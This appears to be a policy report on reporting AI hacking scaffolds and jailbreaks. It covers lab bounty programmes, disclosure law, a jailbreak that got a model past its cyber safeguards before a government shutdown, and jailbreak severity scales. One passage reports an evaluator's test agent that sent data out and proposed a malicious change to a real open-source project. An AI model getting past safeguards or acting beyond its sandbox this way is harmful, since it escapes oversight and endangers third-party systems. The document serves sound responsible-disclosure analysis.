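A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. For a scaffold, these would be the code, the prompts and any file of specialist knowledge. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can use to work out the details, such as the advice to have agents share a journal. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a particularly effective option among things that are already public. Attackers have many methods to try, and a paper reporting that one method tripled an agent's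 success rate saves them some of the search.

Withholding the code addresses only the data hazard. Bostrom also noted that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. ARC Evals' description of its tests, for example, encouraged the creator of Auto-GPT. Publishing a striking score is therefore likely to raise r.

Secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A finder who announces that a technique is too dangerous to release tells attackers that it exists and works. Reporting it quietly to a lab avoids this.

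Bostrom wasn't arguing for general secrecy. He didn't try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, and he wrote that the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard didn't exist. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them. His categories are most useful for deciding which parts of a finding to hold back.

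### The unilateralist's curse

A finder may also be wrong about whether publication is safe, and the danger grows with the number of people who could make the same mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful action will go ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough.

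If N people decide independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 20 people who have independently discovered the same dangerous scaffold, each with a 5% chance of making that mistake, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes, for example because they had all read the same arguments. If they all judged alike, it would be 5%.

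By the same formula, if one of the 20 finders decides never to publish, the chance that one of the other 19 does is still 62%, only two percentage points lower. A shared rule, or a body that all 20 consult, could reduce the risk much further.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can pool their information, although that may be impossible if they don't know about each other or if the information is itself dangerous. They can require a larger estimated benefit before acting alone. In one worked example, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the size of a typical error. With four people, it should be at least about the size of a typical error. People can also defer to an existing institution, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority of those able to act would agree. In 1974, many American microbiologists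 paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until participants at a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

People who discover a scaffolding technique usually can't vote on whether to publish it, because they don't know who else has found it. They can still ask a few well-informed people who have no stake in publication, and take it seriously if most of them object. ARC Evals did something like this when it deferred to its worried reviewers rather than its own guess.

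*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises this argument by pointing to a concession in the original paper, which accepts that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have partly corrected another bias. Security researchers today aren't known for being too deferential, so that defence of acting alone is less convincing for them.

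*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse isn't a general flaw of collective action, because people can avoid it by allowing for their own fallibility. The original paper makes the same point, and the higher bar for acting is one way to allow for fallibility. But to set that bar, a finder needs some idea of how many others could publish, and often won't have one.

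### When one party can impose secrecy

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement, because one mistaken person can block something that would have helped. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example.

Suppose publishing a scaffold would do more good than harm, but five parties have to approve it, perhaps the finder's employer, two labs, an evaluator and a government office. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will, in which case defenders never get the technique. Adding recipients to a private report therefore has a downside if each of them gains a veto, even though each might also help reduce the risk.

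A lab usually has no formal veto over an outsider's work, but it gets one in practice if the finder treats its request for silence as final, as the Illinois group apparently did with OpenAI's request. A company can also seek a veto in court, as Cisco did when it sued Lynn. A finder can consult several recipients without giving any of them a veto by setting a publication date in the first report and moving it only for a specific reason, such as a mitigation that will be ready two weeks after that date.

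## Where can a finder report a technique today?

None of the large AI labs appears to have a reporting programme designed for scaffolds. As of late 2026, their programmes accept reports of jailbreaks or ordinary security flaws, and a technique that makes a model better at hacking without bypassing a safeguard is usually neither. FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form launched in July 2026, is the closest fit because it also accepts reports of hazards that haven't harmed anyone yet. A finder can write to an evaluator or a government office instead, but should first consider what the recipient might do. In June 2026 a finding about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the US government, and the model was offline worldwide three days after its release.

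### What the labs accept

Drawing on experience, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper had reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs before release.

Anthropic's most open channel is a programme on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports from security researchers. The programme accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, meaning prompts that get the model to help with hacking tasks its safeguards should block. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It grades them itself, though it has published a draft of the scale it wants to use.

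The programme's rules exclude scaffolds that bypass no safeguard, so whether a finder can report one depends largely on the model it runs on. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find. A scaffold that gets Fable 5 to do any of these things has bypassed a safeguard, so the finder could report it as a jailbreak, even if its designer only wanted a better agent. The same scaffold might not bypass any safeguard on an open-weight model.

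A finder who tests on Fable 5 should also check which model handled each request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A scaffold that makes hundreds of calls could run partly on the weaker model, and the result would then be weak evidence of what the scaffold does for Fable 5.

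The terms are much stricter for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for these. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA, and the company grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these restrictions are indefinite, whereas an embargo on a software flaw traditionally lasted a few months.

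An agreement like this would be especially unsuitable for scaffolds, which may work with every company's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it's unclear whether someone who has signed is allowed to tell a second lab about a jailbreak that affects both. A finder who joined one lab's bounty to report a scaffold could therefore lose the right to warn the others, and the lab might still reject the report as out of scope.

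Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and refers people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found that one lets a user mark a single answer as unsafe and another is for legal complaints. Neither has room to explain a method, so a finder couldn't use them to describe a scaffold.

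SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models to a safety address. A scaffold might count as a "model issue", but the finder may never learn whether anyone read the email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the address a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) with screenshots as evidence, and received only an automated reply.

Well-connected finders do a little better. Gleave's contacts get FAR.AI a hearing, but the labs still dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. A C+ means uneven test validity or elicitation, and little external input. A report on a better scaffold could help with both problems if the labs had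 a way to receive it.

### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare finders from working all this out themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before designing it. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more hadn't heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

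The 12 systems differed widely. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. Even from the written rules, it was hard to tell what a system covered. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted reports on three of them.

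In FLARE-AI, the finder first classifies the problem, and the form then shows only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are required. The finder can then send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and handle the rest alone.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A hacking scaffold might qualify, since labs forbid hacking, but one could object that the scaffold is not a flaw in the model. It fits more easily under "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both flaws and hazards, so a finder can submit a report without settling which term applies.

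CERT/CC, one of FLARE-AI's partners, could alert several labs at once, which no single lab's programme does. But it can't take on every valid report, and it seems likely to turn down an unfamiliar kind of report about a problem that has no vendor to fix it.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Of these details, most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. A finder reporting a scaffold should also include the token budget, the number of attempts and the score of a good ordinary scaffold on the same tasks. It would also be sensible to send most recipients a summary and give the code only to those who need to run it.

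Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs a bounty called 0DIN that also keeps grading independent of the labs. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a published method that uses five standard tests to score how widely a jailbreak can be reused and how accurate and detailed the resulting answers are. But the method measures forbidden answers, so it can measure little about a scaffold that never prompts the model for one.

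### Evaluators and governments

Evaluators have the most direct use for a new scaffold, because they can run it on several companies' models and compare it with their own scaffolds. In November 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered outsiders a bounty for new agent scaffolds, but the call had a closing date and was meant for people who wanted to build something for the institute. Someone who already has a dangerous technique would probably have to write to an evaluator directly and negotiate the terms of secrecy.

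The US government had no standing process for handling jailbreaks in June 2026, judging by *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS called for CAISI and the NSA to set one up. That would give reports to the NSA, which kept the EternalBlue exploit secret for more than five years.

A government clearinghouse for software flaws may now exist under section 2(d) of President Trump's June 2, 2026, executive order on AI innovation and security. Anthropic describes it as an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities and has promised to take part. That description is a better fit for the flaws an agent finds than for the agent's scaffold. Anthropic doesn't say whether the public can send reports there. CNAS was still asking for a way to handle jailbreaks more than three weeks after the order, so it evidently didn't think the clearinghouse had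 solved that problem.

A technique reported only to a lab may still reach the government. Anthropic has promised to notify the relevant officials when somebody identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. Its government contacts include national security agencies. A finder who doesn't want the technique shared with the government would need to raise this with the lab before sending the code.

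| Channel | Does it take a scaffold that bypasses nothing? | Secrecy | Who grades the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme | No, but making Fable 5 do blocked work counts as a jailbreak | No NDA, with timing coordinated with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bounties | No | NDA with no end date | The lab, on unpublished criteria |
| Google's feedback tools | No room to describe one | No agreed embargo | Google |
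| SpaceXAI's safety address | Possibly | No agreed embargo | SpaceXAI, if anyone replies |
| 0DIN | Probably not | Allows public disclosure | 0DIN, on a published method |
| FLARE-AI | Yes, as a hazard | The finder chooses the recipients | Each recipient |
| CERT/CC | Doubtful | Usually 45 days, negotiable | CERT/CC |
| An evaluator, by direct contact | Yes, if it is interested | Whatever the two agree | The evaluator |

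### What the law requires and protects

A finder can usually run a hacking scaffold legally on their own copy of a program, but running it against someone else's network without permission is a crime in most countries. Even when the testing is legal, a finder could lose their account with the lab that supplies the model, because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing a model for harmful outputs violates the labs' usage policies. Companies often promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules (a "safe harbour"). That promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its programme, and it is even less likely to cover scaffolds.

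The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging people for good-faith security research makes federal prosecution in the United States a smaller worry. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a charge. But a scaffold that helps a model plan isn't obviously a "security flaw", and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors.

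Publishing a hacking tool can also put the finder at legal risk. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a program while believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. A finder who had just warned a lab that this was likely might struggle to deny that belief later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers stronger protection, but to fewer people. Companies that sign it must give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and must not retaliate against them for testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators have to follow the company's disclosure policy, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. One accepted reason is that publication would materially increase a large-scale risk, and a company would probably cite this to delay publication of a powerful hacking scaffold. The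 company selects the evaluators, so someone who finds a technique without having been selected doesn't get this protection.

The code requires companies to update their risk report on a model when they have reason to think the assessment is materially wrong, for instance because better ways of testing have appeared. A finder who can show that a new scaffold takes a model past a danger threshold could cite this duty in the first message to the company.

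California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less helpful before any harm occurs. It requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the office must also accept reports from the public. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. A scaffold on the finder's laptop fits none of these categories. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developers.

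None of these laws or policies requires an independent finder to report a scaffold to anyone. They place duties on developers, and most of those duties begin after something has gone wrong.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

The Fable 5 case is the best recent test of what happens when a finding reaches a government before anyone has agreed how serious it is, although the finding was a jailbreak rather than a scaffolding technique. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations. On June 12, the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According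 to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to The Hacker News, which was summarising reports by several other outlets.

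The government and Anthropic described what followed very differently. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had come forward with the jailbreak. He said Anthropic had refused to fix it and had prioritized keeping its consumer product available over safety.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model.

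Anthropic later tested this more thoroughly. Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. All of the models Anthropic tried (at least eight), including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. By that measure, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, came to a similar conclusion. She told The Atlantic that the result was "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her account is the most independent of the three, though Anthropic, one of the parties, gave her a copy of the report. She said the company wasn't paying her.

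Sacks and Anthropic could both be partly right. Amazon may have told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic may have judged it minor and left it alone. In its statement, the company said that the jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were harmless or minor. The public accounts don't establish when Amazon told each of them, or what it asked them to do. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive, since the news site Semafor reported that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

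During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks innocent programming requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

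The report produced a fix, but the response also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend their systems. The most informative test was to give the same tasks to weaker models, but nobody seems to have run it and shared the result before the directive. Anthropic could run it but had a product to protect. The government had no agreed way to measure the danger, although it could shut the model down.

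This is a reason to involve an evaluator early when reporting a scaffold, either before the lab or at the same time. The evaluator could compare the scaffold with existing ones and attach the result to the report, so the next reader knows the uplift. A non-profit may be a better choice than a government body. CAISI has the expertise, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive.

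However, a long delay in telling the lab may make it harder to find out who else was using the technique in the meantime. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If a finder waits two months, the company may no longer have the relevant records.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the shutdown, Anthropic published the draft severity scale that it had been writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The top score for capability gain, 4, is for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up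 experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. A technique that works on the first prompt scores higher for ease of weaponization than one that needs many skilled retries.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

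This is why a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell would now rate CJS-0, though it would have been a serious gain for an attacker in December 2021. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example that rates CJS-4, at the top of the scale, in which a publicly shared prompt disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber compared the scale with CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. According to the newsletter, many organisations misused CVSS by fixing flaws in order of score, without checking whether attackers were using them or could reach the affected system. CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' patching deadlines on CVSS. The newsletter predicts the same problem with jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous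 in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

This criticism matters even more for scaffolds, because a model's scaffold largely determines what it can reach and what it can do alone, and the CJS scale measures neither. CNAS's competing proposal comes a little closer. It would grade jailbreaks on universality, the danger of the unlocked content, how widely the technique could spread, and "depth", which ranges from a single reply through longer conversations to long agent tasks.

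Resilient Cyber also doubts that labs should maintain a scale for grading failures of their own products. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to maintain it. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security standards, and it is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable. For now, the industry is still developing its own scales. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed another CVSS-style scale in November 2026.

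### Scoring a scaffold

The CJS scale is for jailbreaks, but a finder can also use its axes as a checklist. For example, a hypothetical scaffold breaks into test networks about twice as often as the best free framework. It works with any capable model and on many types of flaw, and an attacker only has to type one command. The scores below for this scaffold are one plausible reading of the draft, assuming that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

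| Axis | Reported privately | Published with code | Later, when free frameworks do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 4 | 4 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 4 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | 10 points | 14 points | CJS-0 |

Breadth and ease hardly distinguish one good scaffold from another, because most work on many kinds of target and are designed to run a model without constant human help. Differences in their scores therefore depend mostly on capability gain, which is the hardest axis to score. A finder who compared the new scaffold with a weak one might claim a 4.

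Anthropic also lowers the score for capability gain if an attacker needs expertise to separate the good results from the bad. AISLE's free scanner would have scored poorly on this measure because it raised many false alarms. The version with clearbluejar's extra checking stage might score higher even though it found no new flaws.

Graders could disagree most about a scaffold that only makes familiar attacks easier. The NCSC's view that Artex and similar frameworks added no new capability seems to imply a capability gain of 0, and therefore CJS-0. But according to Mitchell's summary of the scale, a technique is severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes, so the same frameworks could score well above 0. A finder with such a scaffold should report the expertise, time and resources each successful attack took, as well as the success rate, so that a grader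 can see the gain.

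## What rewards and conflicts of interest shape reporting?

Most people who discover a scaffolding technique gain little by reporting it privately. Academics build careers on publication, start-ups sell what their scaffolds can do, and independent finders may earn more by using a technique than by handing it over. A lab can use a report to reduce the danger, but it can also build the technique into its own products. Paying finders might help, since Google received more reports of the most valuable software flaws after it raised its rewards. But AI-written reports have overwhelmed several bounty programmes, and there is little evidence yet about paying for reports of scaffolding techniques.

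### What finders stand to gain

Academics need to publish a technique first to get credit for it, and dozens of papers on hacking agents appear each year, so a group that stays silent for several months could easily lose that credit. Other researchers also expect enough detail to repeat the work, which is the detail an AI lab is likely to want kept quiet. The Illinois group agreed to OpenAI's request for secrecy and then had no public evidence to answer Rohlf's doubts. Academics can much more easily accept a short embargo with a fixed end, because peer review often takes months anyway.

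A start-up's technique may be its product, which is a reason to keep it secret. AISLE keeps its best system private, and other start-ups seem reluctant even to show what theirs can do. When the non-profit Palisade Research recruited AI teams for a hacking contest in March 2025, it invited nine start-ups that build AI for attacks. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that none accepted and most never replied, although a good result would have been free advertising. They guess that the companies had customers who needed no public proof, or were already credible because they ranked highly in bug bounty programmes.

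If the guess about rankings is right, bounties that encourage people to report flaws probably also discourage them from sharing the techniques they used. Someone with a better scaffold than everyone else's can use it to find flaws and collect the rewards, but only until competitors have it too.

Some companies do publish. One start-up, which had spent about 500 hours on an open framework called CAI, asked to join Palisade's contest without being invited. In August 2026 Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, described the architecture of its harness for finding flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the harness found more than 100 critical flaws in two days on one job. Figures like that attract clients, and a company can publish them without releasing working code.

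Independent finders can earn money and a reputation from bounties. The think tank Rethink Priorities noted in a 2023 study of AI bounties that the top 22 hackers on HackerOne had each earned over $1 million. But the labs' current programmes pay for a scaffold only if it bypasses a safeguard, and publishing a scaffold can bring legal trouble. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that a US federal judge had ordered published research on iPhone exploits to be deleted because of trade secrets. Trade-secret claims are most dangerous for finders who have worked for the company or signed an agreement with it.

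Private buyers offer far more for some exploits than bounty programs do. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertises $5 million to $7 million for a chain of flaws that lets an attacker take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits and said its end customer was a non-NATO country. Brokers may pay more or less than these advertised prices. Operation Zero's chief executive said rivals probably offered more than their public lists showed, according to SecurityWeek.

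A scaffold would be harder to sell than a phone exploit. Phone exploits are expensive because modern phones have good defences and an attack usually needs several flaws at once, whereas several hacking scaffolds are available for free. A buyer also can't easily judge whether a scaffold is better without seeing how it works, and may then no longer need to pay for it. Someone who found an exceptional scaffold and cared only about money would probably keep it and sell the exploits it found, without telling the labs or the makers of the software.

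### Why a lab is a different kind of recipient

A lab that receives a report of a scaffolding technique may be able to use it to improve its own products, whereas a software vendor can repair, ignore or hide a reported flaw but has no use for it in a product. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, and a method that keeps an agent working for ten hours on breaking into a network may also keep it working that long on a customer's program. A lab that receives the code could retest its models and strengthen its safeguards, add the method to its own agent, or do both.

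Doing both may be fine, since the lab's customers include defenders and the lab can monitor how people use its agent. But the two uses can conflict. A lab that wants a lead over its rivals benefits from a long embargo, because its engineers can use the technique while competitors don't know about it. That gives it little reason to warn them, though their models may need retesting just as much. And if blocking misuse would make the product worse, the lab's safety and product teams will want different things.

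There seems to be no public case of a lab taking a reported hacking technique for its products, but outsiders would struggle to recognise one because the lab's own engineers might have had the same idea. A finder can ask for a written promise that the lab will use the material only for testing and safeguards. This protects a large codebase better than an idea that fits in a sentence, because engineers can't forget the idea once they have read it.

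A vendor may also decide that misuse isn't its problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, quotes a vendor's view in its title. A vendor could easily apply that view to scaffolds and use it as an excuse to pay nothing for reports about them.

### Reasons to play down a report

Labs grade the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts labs to understate a jailbreak's severity, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. The temptation may be greater with a scaffold. A jailbreak is embarrassing, but a scaffold that takes a model past a danger threshold could oblige the lab to add expensive safeguards or hold back a release. Commercial interest can also discourage understatement, because labs sell their models to security teams, and a high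 score for finding flaws is good marketing.

Fear of lawsuits gives labs a motive to avoid a written record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A lab might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. As evidence of this fear, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position.

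The testimony shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but not that any lab has ignored a report for that reason. A staff shortage would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring a report doesn't remove the evidence either, since the finder keeps a copy of the email. A lab that disregarded a clear warning could look worse in court than one that investigated.

Outside pressure can change how a lab behaves. Anthropic set up its programme for hacking jailbreaks after the government's action against Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the programme is so much more open than the one for weapons.

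### What evaluators want

A finder who worries that a lab will copy the technique may prefer to report it to an evaluator, which usually has no agent of its own to sell and gains from learning that earlier tests missed something. Evaluators can also run tests that outsiders can't. For example, developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour, so it can measure what a scaffold adds without refusals skewing the result.

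But that access depends on the developers' goodwill. AISI writes that developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible, but a developer can stop at any time. In September 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing. An evaluator that needs a lab's cooperation for its next test may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the lab. Evaluators may also be tempted to lead with their most alarming number if they want to draw attention to AI risk.

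Evaluators can have accidents too. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, and they stopped all related tests. Before sending an evaluator a scaffold that is good at attacking networks, a finder should ask how the evaluator will contain it.

### What money changed in bug bounties

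Google provides the best evidence of what larger rewards do. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the rewards for its least important systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

The number of flaws from reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose 211%, from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, while the average payment for them rose 157%. This is an elasticity of 1.34, meaning each 1% rise in payment went with a 1.34% rise in such flaws. For all flaws of at least high severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the rewards caused this.

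Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant change, which makes coincidence less likely. The estimates are still rough, since the elasticity of 1.34 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 5.39. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

The larger rewards led experienced researchers to look for more valuable flaws. They also attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, some perhaps from other companies' programmes, but didn't increase the number of newcomers each month. A large reward for scaffolds might also attract a few skilled builders. If only one lab offered it, that lab might just get reports that would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

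These data end in 2024, before AI made reports so easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in early 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had first asked reporters to declare whether they used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg also tried bans, which people could get around by opening new accounts, and public shaming, which helped a little.

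Then the reports got better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, even though reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Nearly all the reports still used AI, and people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so much of the improvement probably came from better models rather than from the end of payments.

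Paid programmes have continued to struggle. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because it was receiving more and more automated submissions, most of them invalid (company announcement quoted in Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, paused payouts because AI had made flaws easier to find. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* explains that the programme had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, a split that no longer made sense. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that bounty companies have responded to low-quality AI reports with stricter vetting and AI filters.

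A bounty for scaffolds could be even harder to manage, since a reviewer may have to run an agent many times to check one claim.

Rewards also tend to come with conditions. Rethink Priorities warned that a private bounty could lead people to stay silent about dangers they would have found and published anyway. The labs' weapons bounties create that risk because their confidentiality terms still apply after a problem is fixed. The terms may also put off the people the labs most need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

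### Paying for scaffolds

In late 2024, AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds that made agents better at planning, carrying out tasks and coding, and it also asked for new tests of dangerous capabilities. Applicants had to send a proposal by December 14, and those AISI's technical staff selected had until March 15, 2025, to deliver the work.

AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total. Applicants building tests also got £2,000 for computing if they reached the second stage. AISI set out the payment terms for scaffolds separately, but at the hourly rate for tests, developers of a scaffold that took as long to build as CAI would earn £50,000 to £100,000.

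AISI doesn't appear to have published any results from the bounty. It may have good reasons to keep a powerful scaffold secret, but it could publish how many scaffolds it bought and how much they raised scores. Without those figures, someone who finds a new scaffold can't tell whether AISI found the earlier ones useful or what they were worth.

Palisade paid for performance instead. Its first contest, on March 14–16, 2025, offered $7,500 in prizes and gave 403 registered teams 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A week later, Palisade ran an AI track in Cyber Apocalypse, a competition with more than 8,000 human teams and 62 puzzles.

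| Agent | Work on the scaffold | First contest | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Existing product with new prompts | 19 solved, 21st place | 5 solved, 2,496th place |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 solved, 33rd place | Did not enter |
| React&Plan, run by Palisade | Palisade's earlier design | 14 solved, 66th place | 2 solved, 3,199th place |

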